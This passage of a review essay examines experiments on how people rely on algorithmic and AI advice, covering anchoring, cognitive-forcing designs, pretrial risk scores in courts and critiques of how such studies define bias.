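*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) compared the two orders again and found no difference in accuracy. Its 531 crowdworkers predicted whether people sentenced in Pennsylvania would be rearrested within three years. Everyone began with 14 cases without a score and learned the outcome after each one. They then judged 25 cases with a model's estimate. About half the participants saw the estimate with the case, and the rest saw it only after recording an answer. Participants gave both a probability and a yes-or-no prediction for every case.

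The yes-or-no predictions were right 57.4% of the time when people saw the score first and 57.6% when they decided first. The model was right about 66% of the time. Deciding first added roughly eight seconds per case.

The probabilities did differ. Deciding first brought people closer to the model's estimate, although one would expect a safeguard against anchoring to keep them further away. People who decided first started an average of 18.8 percentage points from the estimate and ended 13.3 points from it, with a mean influence of 37%. People who saw the estimate from the start ended 16.1 points from it.

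In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the model's score from the start were no closer to it than people who predicted once without it and again after seeing it. The paper concludes more broadly that participants did not anchor on the model, which the data don't establish. The score probably had some influence on the people who saw it from the start, because their predictions were closer to it than the other group's first predictions. Testing whether that influence was excessive would require varying the score for the same case, as Vaccaro and Waldo did.

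Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people may want to show that they have thought for themselves. Those who have already recorded an answer can then comfortably accept the model's figure, while those who see the figure first may depart from it to avoid seeming to copy. Participants who guessed ages in Rader and colleagues' experiments also moved away from advice that they saw first. Another possible explanation is that people who decide first come to trust the model more because they notice how often it agrees with them, but they did not report more trust.

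The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Green and Chen found a difference of about 0.01 on the Brier scale, and a count of right and wrong yes-or-no answers could easily miss an effect that small. Fogliato and colleagues' participants also showed no sign of becoming more accurate over the course of the survey. If Update worked mainly because people learned about typical risks from it, it would have no advantage in a group that did not learn. These participants may not have been trying very hard, since their median time per assessment was 10 seconds.

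The conflicting findings on race are harder to reconcile. Fogliato and colleagues looked for the disparity that Green and Chen had reported, but found that the score influenced predictions about equally for black and white offenders. Their model, unlike Green and Chen's, used race as an input, and their cases came from sentencing in one state. Until someone explains why the results differ, the large reduction in Update is a promising result from a single experiment.

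Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed Fogliato and colleagues' data and disputed the conclusion that the order made little difference. They distinguish two ways of using advice badly. Suppose a loan officer and a model disagree about ten files, and the model is right about seven. If the officer follows the model only twice, she loses accuracy by relying on it too little, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. If she follows it on four files where it is right and three where it is wrong, she gets only four of the ten right, when always following the model would have given her seven. They call this discrimination loss, because she followed the model the right number of times but on the wrong files.

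In the decide-first order, reliance loss was lower and discrimination loss was slightly higher. Overall, people came closer to following the model the right amount, but they were no better at choosing when to follow it, which agrees with Green and Chen's finding that people in Update could not tell good scores from bad. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats each final answer as a choice between the person's own answer and the model's, whereas people who give probabilities often settle somewhere in between.

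### From crowdworkers to judges

Vaccaro and Waldo, Green and Chen, and Fogliato and colleagues published their studies between 2019 and 2021, before AI chatbots were in wide use. They all recruited crowdworkers, who risked a small bonus, while a judge's decision can put someone in jail.

A judge also has to decide what to do about a predicted risk. Even in Fogliato and colleagues' survey, people who revised a probability often left their yes-or-no answer alone. They changed only 10.2% of those answers after seeing the score, and agreement with the model rose from 61.7% to 65.4%. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, asked 2,140 laypeople to make simulated decisions about pretrial release and government home improvement loans. Scores made their risk predictions more accurate but also changed how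 much weight they gave to risk. In the loan task, participants became less willing to lend at every level of perceived risk, which cut the aid they granted by 8.3%. In the pretrial task, they reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, and the racial disparity in detention grew by 1.9%. A second round of deliberation could therefore improve a judge's estimate of risk without reversing the score's effect on how much weight the judge gives to that risk.

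*Man and Machine*, a March 2026 review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, is the most recent overview of research on real courts. Experiments with written cases have found both anchoring and confirmation bias in judges, so legal training does not remove either. In actual courts, however, the review finds that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the scores, and the available studies do not suggest that judges rely on them too much.

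The best evidence comes from a field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes how judges there received a pretrial risk score in some cases but not others over 30 months between 2017 and 2019. The score came from the Public Safety Assessment, which rates defendants on nine factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in a sample of 1,891, judges who received the score followed its recommendation about 70% of the time. But they wrongly detained or wrongly released people at about the same rates as judges without it.

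The 70% figure doesn't measure the score's influence, because judges would have made many of the same decisions without it. The lack of an average effect doesn't rule out anchoring either, since the score could have improved some decisions and worsened others to a similar degree. The design may also have hidden some of the effect. If judges learned from scored cases, as Green and Chen's participants seem to have done, they could have applied what they learned to unscored cases, which would shrink the measured difference between the two.

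*Triage Score* (2026) describes a second, later trial in Utah, where judges made their first decision about release from paper files and an online system, without a live hearing. The researchers obtained the materials the judges had seen, which makes it easier to work out what a judge could have known beyond the score. Like the Wisconsin trial, the Utah trial compared decisions made with and without a score, so it does not test whether judges do better when they decide before seeing the score.

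Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, who found that a sentencing tool's influence on judges in Virginia fell over time. These courts do not seem to need a second round of deliberation designed to make judges more sceptical of scores. Such a round could even lead to worse decisions where a model is better than the judge. In one simulation, a machine-learning model could have cut pretrial offences, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7%. But judges have reason to be sceptical of some tools. A 2025 analysis of the Public Safety Assessment found that its recommendations misclassified defendants more often than judges did on their own.

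Judges also differ in how well they override a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, in which a minority outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether a defendant will offend or miss court. The evidence is tentative because the sample is small, but it suggests that a second round in court should direct judges to relevant facts that the model lacks. If judges are asked only to reconsider the score, the weaker ones could act on the out-of-state address again.

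## Making people think before they accept: the meal-substitution experiment

Green and Chen's participants saw almost the same facts as the model, so they had little chance of catching its mistakes. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) chose a task in which a careful person could catch the AI's mistakes. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They picked the ingredient to remove and its replacement from separate lists of about ten. A simulated AI gave correct advice on 75% of the questions.

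When the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates in the meal. For a plate of chicken, carrots and rice, it would list only the chicken and carrots and suggest replacements for the carrots. Its explanation gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity for each replacement, and those figures could all be accurate for carrots. To find the error, a participant had to look back at the photograph and notice the rice.

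Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people seldom check explanations in this way. They thought people form a general impression of an AI's competence and accept or reject its advice on that basis. The mere presence of an explanation may even strengthen a good impression. They therefore used cognitive forcing to interrupt quick acceptance at the moment of decision.

### Five ways of giving the same advice

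Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three forcing designs withheld the advice at first. In "update", participants answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer. In "wait", they looked at the meal for 30 seconds while the screen displayed a message that the AI was processing the image. In "on demand", they saw the advice only if they clicked a button. Some participants also answered questions without any AI.

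The researchers recruited 260 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 199. They dropped 49 who had mostly chosen to remove ingredients that weren't on the plate, and 12 who had seen only designs the paper does not cover. Each person answered two blocks of 12 scored questions, with a different design in each block. The AI was wrong on three questions per block.

All three forcing designs let people study the meal before they saw the suggestion. They therefore follow the decide-first order, or nearly so, and the results offer little guidance for a reviewer who must think again after seeing a score.

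| Choice of ingredient to replace | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: participant chose correctly | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: participant followed the AI | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: participant made another mistake | – | 27% | 26% |
| All questions: participant chose correctly | 42% | 56% | 57% |

On questions where the AI's advice was wrong, people chose the right ingredient 49% of the time without AI but only 8% of the time with the ordinary designs, slightly worse than picking from the list at random. The forcing designs raised that to 27% and cut the share who followed the AI from 64% to 48%, both statistically significant changes. People using the forcing designs still did much worse on these questions than people who had no help.

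Participants could see the evidence of the error, so this looks more like automation bias than anchoring. But the experiment can't separate the two, because a participant who noticed the rice and still felt drawn to the AI's answer would be counted the same as one who never looked.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, but the experiment was too small to rank them, so one could still be much better than the others. The comparisons with the ordinary designs used 663 decisions about wrong suggestions across five designs, or roughly 44 people per design making three such decisions each.

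### How much good advice people lost

Forcing people to think first helped when the AI was wrong, but accuracy over all questions rose only from 56% to 57%, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues' averages can be used to estimate how much worse.

Out of 1,000 ingredient choices, the AI is wrong on 250. Forcing raised the share of correct answers on those 250 by 19 points, or about 48 choices. The total number of correct choices rose by only about 10, so people must have made about 38 fewer correct choices among the 750 where the AI was right, a loss of 5 points, from roughly 72% to 67%. Under the break-even condition, a loss of 6.3 points would have cancelled the whole gain. The calculation uses correct answers instead of advice followed because participants had about ten options, not two. Because the published figures are rounded, the loss could be from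 about 3 to 7 points, and chance differences between participants widen that range.

If the same gain and loss held with other AIs, forcing would stop improving overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing would lead to nearly four fewer correct answers in every hundred. These estimates are rough, because people might treat a more accurate AI differently, but they suggest that the AI in this experiment, which was right 75% of the time, was close to the limit.

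Forcing did less well on the full task, which also required participants to pick the best replacement. They were fully correct on 35% of all questions with the ordinary designs and 33% with forcing, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised fully correct answers from 3% to 9%. By the same arithmetic, it lowered them by nearly 5 points when the AI was right, and any loss above 2 points would have outweighed the gain.

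Buçinca and colleagues predicted that forcing would improve decisions overall, but they report that the data did not support this. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have chosen the right ingredient 75% of the time, far more often than participants in any group. In the ordinary designs, by the same approximate calculation, people followed wrong advice about 160 times in 1,000 choices and failed to use right advice about 210 times, so under-reliance was already causing more errors than the over-reliance the experiment set out to reduce. With forcing, the figures were about 120 and 250.

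### Who disliked the interruptions, and who gained from them

The paper's abstract reports a trade-off: people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The direct comparisons only weakly support this. On five-point scales, trust averaged 3.91 for the ordinary designs and 3.72 for the forcing designs, and willingness to use the system often averaged 3.78 and 3.62. Neither difference was significant. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but not as more difficult to work with.

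The evidence for a trade-off is mostly correlational. People who trusted and liked a system more did worse when its advice was wrong. The design need not have caused this, since people who trust an AI are more likely to follow its mistakes. Nevertheless, in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, Buçinca says that participants disliked the interventions. Another interviewee expects professionals in medicine or law to accept the extra effort, but users of consumer products to abandon systems that demand it.

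Buçinca and colleagues also asked whether forcing helped some people more than others. They used four questionnaire items to measure need for cognition, a stable personality trait that reflects how much a person enjoys demanding mental work. They then split participants into a high and a low half.

When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% in the high half and from 3% to 6% in the low half, though the low half's rise could be chance. The share of answers that followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient fell from 77% to 57% in the high half and from 50% to 37% in the low half, where the change was again not significant. The researchers conclude that forcing may widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking and people who don't. That gap was already large. Over all questions, the high half chose the right ingredient 67% of the time and the low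 half 44%.

When the AI was wrong, however, both halves improved by similar amounts on the choice of ingredient, from 8% to 29% correct in the high half and from 9% to 26% in the low half. The researchers also tested each half separately, and a significant gain in only one half doesn't establish that the gains differ. One explanation that fits all these figures is that forcing helped both halves notice the rice, but the high half was better at finding a good substitute.

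The half of participants higher in need for cognition gained most from forcing but also liked it least. Their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their willingness to use the system from 3.75 to 3.44, while the lower half rated the two kinds of design similarly. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest stricter interventions for people low in need for cognition, who might accept them, and interrupting people only in the small share of cases where doing so is likely to change the result. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also treats need for cognition as an important individual difference when a system adapts its help to people.

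### Advice on request

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, ran three experiments on delayed advice. Non-experts decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with advice from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but makes people reject or miss more correct advice, though each experiment supports a somewhat different version of that conclusion.

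In the first, 80 people judged 160 pairs of faces. For half the pairs, the AI's verdict appeared with the photographs, and for the other half, people could press a key to see it. They did so on only 26.5% of those pairs. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. When people had to request the verdict, they did slightly worse on pairs the AI got right and somewhat better on pairs it got wrong, though the improvement could be due to chance.

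When people asked for the verdict, they were more likely to agree with it than when it appeared automatically. Kokje and colleagues think they asked when they could not decide, and a person who cannot decide will struggle to recognise a wrong answer. People avoided the AI's mistakes mainly on pairs for which they hadn't asked, and on those pairs they also missed its correct verdicts. Some of the benefit in the meal experiment may have arisen in the same way, since participants in the "on demand" design who never clicked the button could not have been misled. Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three forcing designs in their main results, so it's hard to tell.

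In the second experiment, 77 participants always saw the AI's verdict and could request its similarity score for the two faces. They requested it on 12.6% of pairs, and then agreed with the AI less often than when the score appeared automatically. When the verdict was right, this made them less accurate. Kokje and colleagues infer that people asked for the score when they already doubted the verdict and that seeing it did not remove the doubt. Confirmation bias would produce this pattern, but so would a tendency to request the score for the hardest pairs.

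### Advice only after a disagreement

In the third experiment, 86 people recorded a first answer, saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted them, and could then change their answer. Kokje and colleagues compared this with an ordinary display that showed the verdict with the photographs. The figures below are their percentages converted to mistakes per 1,000 pairs.

| Mistakes per 1,000 face pairs | Verdict shown with the pair | Verdict shown only after a disagreement |
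|---|---|---|
| Went against a correct AI verdict | 56 | 40 |
| Followed a wrong verdict they had seen | 21 | 9 |
| Gave the same wrong answer as the AI and never saw a verdict | – | 19 |
| Total | 77 | 68 |

Both kinds of mistake became less common among the verdicts that people saw. But when a person's first answer matched a wrong verdict, the screen showed nothing and the mistake stood. Counting those cases, people shared the AI's mistakes more often than with the ordinary display (28 times against 21) and went against correct verdicts less often. The general conclusion that over-reliance falls and under-reliance rises is therefore reversed for this design when all decisions are counted. People did accept the correct verdicts they saw less often than with the ordinary display, but they saw those verdicts only after a disagreement, so the comparison left out the easy pairs on which everyone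 agreed.

The 19 unchallenged mistakes are a form of false confirmation, because Kokje and colleagues had told participants that they would see the AI's verdict only if it disagreed with them. A participant who saw no verdict could infer that the AI agreed.

People handled disagreements with the AI fairly well. In 1,000 pairs, they would disagree with it about 154 times, with the AI right in about 98 cases and the person right in the other 56. People switched to the AI's answer in 59% of the cases where it was right and 16% of those where it was wrong. They therefore finished with the right answer in about 105 of the 154 cases, compared with 98 if they had always switched and 56 if they had never switched.

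Green and Chen's participants showed no such ability to tell good advice from bad, but a person comparing faces can look at the photographs again. Final accuracy was 93.2%, slightly above the AI's 92.5% but not significantly different from accuracy with the ordinary display.

People still stuck to their first answers too often, keeping 41% of the wrong answers that the AI had correctly challenged. Those who switched to the right answer were no more confident than people who made mistakes, while those who correctly rejected the AI's advice were more confident. This fits the tendency to overweight one's own first judgement, but Kokje and colleagues did not measure confidence in the ordinary display, so the comparison is incomplete. The evidence on wrong verdicts is also limited, because each participant saw only three per design.

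### Showing part of an explanation

Another way to make people think is to give them only part of the explanation, so that they have to do some of the reasoning themselves. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) looks back on an earlier study in which de Jong and three co-authors tried to reduce over-reliance with these partial explanations, a form of cognitive forcing.

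As in the meal experiment, the effect depended on need for cognition, and it also depended on the difficulty of the task. People engaged with the partial explanation when they felt able to solve the problem themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. This seriously limits forcing as a safeguard, because a loan officer would think for herself about an application she finds easy and defer to the model on one she finds hard, even if the model is least reliable on the hard ones.

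de Jong connects this with *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), which found that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's explanation against what they expect to gain from it. On that view, following an AI without checking is sometimes a reasonable way to save effort. A forcing design could work by making acceptance slower, but it would do better to make checking easier. In the meal experiment, for example, a screen could mark the recognised ingredients on the photograph, so that the unmarked rice stood out.

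### What an interruption can explain

On the statistics blog founded by Andrew Gelman, computer scientist Jessica Hullman questioned this line of research. She argued that if interrupting people is enough to improve their decisions, they were probably not deliberating before, and the experiment reveals little beyond that. The harder cases are when people think carefully but start from mistaken beliefs or intuitions. In reply to comments, she suggested using such results as a baseline for more elaborate designs, because the effect of a simple interruption shows how much attention alone accounts for.

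Read that way, the meal experiment suggests that inattention was only part of the problem. In the ordinary designs, wrong advice lowered correct choices of ingredient from 49% to 8%. Making participants wait 30 seconds, answer first themselves or ask for the advice recovered 19 of those 41 points, but nearly half of their answers still followed the AI's mistake. The researchers had already removed the 49 people who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate, so the remaining errors did not come from the most careless participants.

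Accuracy over all questions stayed about the same, so the experiment also doesn't show that an interruption is enough to improve decisions. Hullman's objection applies best to the narrower finding that people caught more of the AI's errors.

It is an imperfect baseline for attention, though, because the forcing designs also had other effects. "Update" gave people an answer of their own to defend, and "on demand" let them avoid the advice altogether. A cleaner test would interrupt people for the same length of time after they had seen the suggestion, with nothing new to read and no answer to record. Researchers could then measure how much a first answer or a specific question adds. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports one such comparison with 150 people. Warnings about manipulative chatbot messages reduced compliance with the chatbot's recommendations. Requiring a written response as well had no detectable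 further benefit, but with 30 people per group, the study could have detected only a fairly large one.

If forcing works mainly by catching people's attention, its effect may fade. De Jong points out that most of these experiments last a single session and that people learn to dismiss repeated security warnings without reading them. The meal experiment took participants about 15 minutes. If a bank officer handled 100 applications a day, the same 30-second wait on each would take 50 minutes a day, and after a few weeks the officer might well spend the wait doing something else.

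## More time with the AI's prediction, and the dispute over what counts as bias

In the meal experiment, the 30-second wait came before the AI's suggestion appeared. Rastogi and colleagues instead showed the suggestion first and made participants stay on each case for a set number of seconds. If people anchor because they stop adjusting too soon, more time should move them further from a wrong prediction.

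### Ten seconds or twenty-five

In the first experiment, 47 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk predicted whether school students would pass or fail a class. They saw ten facts about each student, such as past failures, absences and the parents' education. A simple statistical model, trained on the same ten facts, supplied the AI's prediction. Participants practised on 15 students, learning the right answer and the AI's prediction after each one. They then judged 36 more while seeing the AI's prediction, in four blocks of nine. Each block had a different time limit of 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, in random order for each participant.

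To measure anchoring, Rastogi and colleagues needed wrong predictions that participants could recognise as wrong. A model's ordinary mistakes are poorly suited to this because they can be impossible to foresee, as when a student with an excellent record fails. The researchers therefore took eight medium-difficulty cases that the model had predicted correctly and showed participants the opposite prediction. In these "probe" cases, the AI's prediction contradicted the student's record.

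Participants disagreed with the flipped predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. A line fitted to the results rose by one percentage point per second, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 1.8 points, so the true effect of the extra 15 seconds could be as small as 1.5 points or as large as 27.

On the other 28 students, participants disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had. More time apparently cost them no good advice, but it didn't help them catch the model's ordinary mistakes either. The AI was wrong about seven of those 28 students, so even if every disagreement had been justified, participants would have caught only about 40% of its errors. (Collins finds the 10% so low that he suspects a mistake in the chart.)

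The flipped predictions resemble a software fault or a data-entry error, where the output contradicts the file. A loan officer with more time may well notice such an error, but is much less likely to notice that a model has misjudged an applicant whose file is misleading. The experiment may also have measured the effect of haste more than that of reflection. In a pilot, the researchers had found that 10 seconds was barely enough time and 25 seconds was plenty, so the 10-second participants were in a hurry.

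### Giving the time to doubtful predictions

A team that checks thousands of flagged invoices for fraud cannot spend extra time on every one. Rastogi and colleagues worked out how such a team should divide its time. They assumed that extra time makes people more accurate when the AI's confidence is low, but less accurate when it is high, because people talk themselves out of good advice. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend the minimum time on high-confidence predictions and the rest on low-confidence ones. The proof is short because this result follows almost directly from the assumptions.

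They tested the policy on 479 people, who each judged 40 students. The AI's stated probability was at least 75% for half of the students and lower for the rest. This time the model had only seven of the ten facts. It lacked the student's weekly study time, time spent out with friends and enrolment in extra support, which participants could see. It was correct for 60% of the students overall and 70% of those where it was confident, so it was correct for only half of the others, no better than chance.

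| Group | Seconds per student | Correct, all students | Correct when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, equal time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, time set at random | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when unsure | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| AI, more time when unsure, and told why | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Extra time alone made almost no difference. When the AI was unsure and wrong, people with 25 seconds did about one point better than people with 17.5. Based on the slope in the first experiment, the gain should have been seven or eight points. Only the group that was also told whether the AI's confidence was "low" or "high" did clearly better. No group received the label without the extra time, so the experiment cannot separate the label's effect from that of the extra time, as the researchers acknowledge. The label may explain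 most of the improvement, or people may have needed both.

Every group had about the same overall accuracy because the AI's correct predictions helped people about as much as its wrong ones hurt them. The figures for two of the groups can be roughly reconstructed from the published results. People without the AI correctly judged about 70% of the students the AI got right and 50% of those it got wrong. People who had more time when the AI was unsure, but no explanation, correctly judged about 81% and 31%. The AI was right about 24 students and wrong about 16, so the gain of 11 percentage points on the first set roughly offset the loss of 19 on the second.

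The group that was told why it had more time also lost most of its gain. It was 7.4 points more accurate than the equal-time group on a quarter of the students, which should have raised its overall accuracy by almost 1.9 points. Its overall accuracy was only 0.4 points higher, so it must have done slightly worse on the other students.

The pauses also reduced agreement with the AI's confident predictions. People who got extra time without an explanation had only 10 seconds for each of these predictions, which the first experiment suggested would increase agreement. Yet they agreed 84% of the time, compared with 88% in the equal-time group. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that stopping people only on doubtful cases made the AI seem worse than it was. A bank that makes its officers pause on selected files should probably tell them how it selects those files.

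### Collins's objection

Collins argues that these experiments do not demonstrate a bias. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that matched that figure. In the first experiment's test, only 21 of the 36 predictions shown (58.3%) were right. The researchers state that they used the high figure "to induce anchoring bias". Collins replies that people who rely on a source after being told and shown that it is reliable are using information sensibly, and that if the information was false, the fault lies with the people who supplied it.

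Collins also objects to how the second experiment identifies bias. When the AI was wrong, people with the AI did worse than people without it, and the researchers counted this as evidence of harmful anchoring. To avoid that result, participants would have had to ignore the AI completely whenever it was wrong, but they had no way to tell when that was. By the same logic, one could say that anchoring helped when the AI was right, since the groups with the AI did much better on those cases. He observes that the groups that followed wrong advice less often also followed right advice less often, which is why all the groups performed the same overall.

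He also criticizes the evidence. The first experiment relies on one statistical test whose interval barely excludes zero. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance or publish their data, so nobody can check whether another reasonable method would give the same answer. Because they recorded only whether people agreed with the AI, they cannot distinguish people who started from the prediction and adjusted too little from people who defer to the AI unless there is a clear reason not to.

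### What would show a bias

We can check the claim about deception using odds. For the probe students, the model's original probability for the correct outcome was between 60% and 80%, which is odds of between 1.5 and 4 to 1. If an AI is right 85% of the time, the odds in favour of its prediction are 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7 to 1. Suppose the record favours a pass by 4 to 1 and the AI predicts a fail. A participant who believes the 85% figure should conclude that a fail is more likely, by 5.7 to 4, so the best response for that participant was to follow the flipped prediction for all eight students. At the AI's true accuracy of 58.3%, its prediction carries odds of only 1.4 to 1, so the best response was to overrule all eight.

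Participants actually overruled about half of them when given 10 seconds and two-thirds when given 25. Whether this behaviour counts as a bias or its opposite depends on which accuracy figure one uses. Participants followed the AI too little for the accuracy the researchers had told them, and extra time made this worse, but they followed it too much for its true accuracy, so extra time helped.

The calculation is simplified because it treats the record and the prediction as separate evidence, although the model computed the prediction from the record. A participant who realised this might reasonably have suspected a fault when the two conflicted. But the calculation shows why agreement with the AI is a poor measure of anchoring. In the biased Bayesian model, someone who believes the 85% figure behaves exactly like someone who knows the true figure and gives the AI about five times its proper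 weight.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) generalize this kind of objection in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. They argue that researchers should call a decision biased only if a perfectly rational person could have found the best answer from the information participants received. That person would need to know how the experiment scores answers and how the AI's output relates to the truth. Of 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 met this condition for any of their participants. A recurring problem was that the stated accuracy differed from the accuracy participants then experienced.

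A fair test of anchoring would therefore tell participants the AI's real accuracy, pay them by a rule they understand, and vary the prediction for the same case, as Vaccaro and Waldo did. Participants would be biased if they gave the prediction more than the optimal weight.

Even then, following the AI on the wrong questions may hurt people's performance more than following it too often. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered questions from the American law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had blamed over-reliance for some disappointing results. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions reduced their performance far more. A second round that only made people follow the AI less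 often would have left most of that loss in place.

### The reply open to Rastogi

The false accuracy figure cannot explain everything in the first experiment. Each participant worked at all four speeds and was told the same 85% figure throughout, yet disagreement with the flipped predictions rose by 19 points. A general loss of faith in the AI does not explain the rise either, because disagreement on the other 28 students stayed flat. Collins says this selective improvement is missing from the second experiment.

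Collins could answer that someone with 10 seconds has read less of the record, so they have less evidence to weigh against the prediction and are right to rely on it. Rastogi and colleagues partly accept this. They cite a theory that people stop adjusting early because further thought takes more time than it is worth, and that anchoring is therefore a reasonable compromise. The two sides then disagree mainly about whether to call this "bias". Either way, hurried reviewers miss contradictions they would catch with more time.

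A further experiment could settle part of the question by having everyone read the record for the same length of time before seeing the prediction. If people who then had longer to think still moved further from wrong predictions, they would be adjusting away from an anchor. If they didn't, the extra seconds in the original experiment had probably just let people finish reading.

Rastogi and colleagues also defend the 85% figure as realistic, because models often do worse on new cases than on the data used to build them. A bank's loan officers, for example, may be trusting an accuracy figure that was true three years ago. Their trust would be reasonable, but their mistakes would still harm borrowers. This is a good reason to study misplaced trust, but measuring the model's current accuracy and telling the officers would do more to correct it than asking them to spend longer on each file.

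### Pathologists against the clock

The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues avoids some of these problems because its experts did a familiar task with a real model and its real errors. They made tumour-cell estimates first alone and then with the AI, and in each round they had a 10-second countdown for half of the estimates.

| | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the expert's own earlier estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
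| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Average error alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with the AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |

Time pressure increased the AI's influence. A second measure of reliance, which runs from 0 to 1, also rose, from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure strengthens anchoring.

But the experts' own estimates also got worse under time pressure, and a less accurate judge should give more weight to advice. Suppose 0.41 was the right weight for the AI's prediction without a countdown. Using average error as a rough guide to variance, the formula for the most accurate mixture of the two estimates then gives a weight of about 0.47 with a countdown. The experts gave it 0.48, so they may have adapted almost perfectly. Part of the increase may also be statistical, because a hurried first estimate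 is a noisier record of what an expert thinks, and a regression automatically gives noisier figures less weight.

The countdown did not make experts abandon correct judgements more often. In each condition, they crossed the 25% threshold to join the AI in an error in 19 of 280 judgements. Those errors were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points against 19.4 without it, but with only 19 cases per condition the difference is only suggestive.

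The experts also seemed able to tell good advice from bad. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's own and 0.30 when it was further away. Rosbach and colleagues stress the 0.30 as a sign that experts could not fully disregard poor advice. But experts cannot know for certain which advice is poor, so a weight of zero is unrealistic. The difference between the two weights is also exaggerated, because any improvement on a second look counts as movement towards the AI when the AI is closer to the truth, and as keeping to one's own estimate when it is further away.

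A countdown for each image is an artificial pressure, since pathologists usually hurry because they have many specimens to examine. The experiment also reduced the experts' time rather than extending it. Together with the student experiments, it supports protecting reviewers from extreme haste, but neither study shows that reviewers who already have enough time would benefit from a longer wait.

### Adjusting too much

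Collins thinks people usually rely too little on a model, the reverse of the problem Rastogi and colleagues set out to solve. The AI in their study was only about as accurate as the participants, but statistical models often beat people at this sort of prediction, and people who depart from a better model tend to lose accuracy. He replotted data from a 2018 experiment on forecasting. People who had chosen to use a model and could change ten of its forecasts made those forecasts less accurate on average. Those who could change every forecast, but only by up to ten points, left accuracy about the same.

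*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 effects from 106 experiments. On average, people with an AI performed better than people alone (g = 0.64, in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two (g = −0.54), but outperformed both when the person was better (g = 0.46).

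Vaccaro and colleagues mention both over-reliance and under-reliance as possible causes. When there are only two options, though, people with an AI can do worse than the AI alone only by rejecting correct advice, because following wrong advice just repeats the AI's error. In one of the experiments they describe, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and people with the AI 69%. In every 100 reviews, then, people must have rejected correct advice four more times than they rejected wrong advice. When the same researchers asked people to classify birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, people alone 81% and people with the AI 90%. People who know a task well can evidently do better by overruling an AI.

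Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly involved older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) published an update on generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. Across 1,955 effects from 420 papers, people again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). In the 171 effects that allowed a comparison with the better of the person alone and the AI alone, the combination fell short by more than before (g = −0.35). The human checks on the agents' work were small, but the same pattern appeared in an almost entirely separate set of studies.

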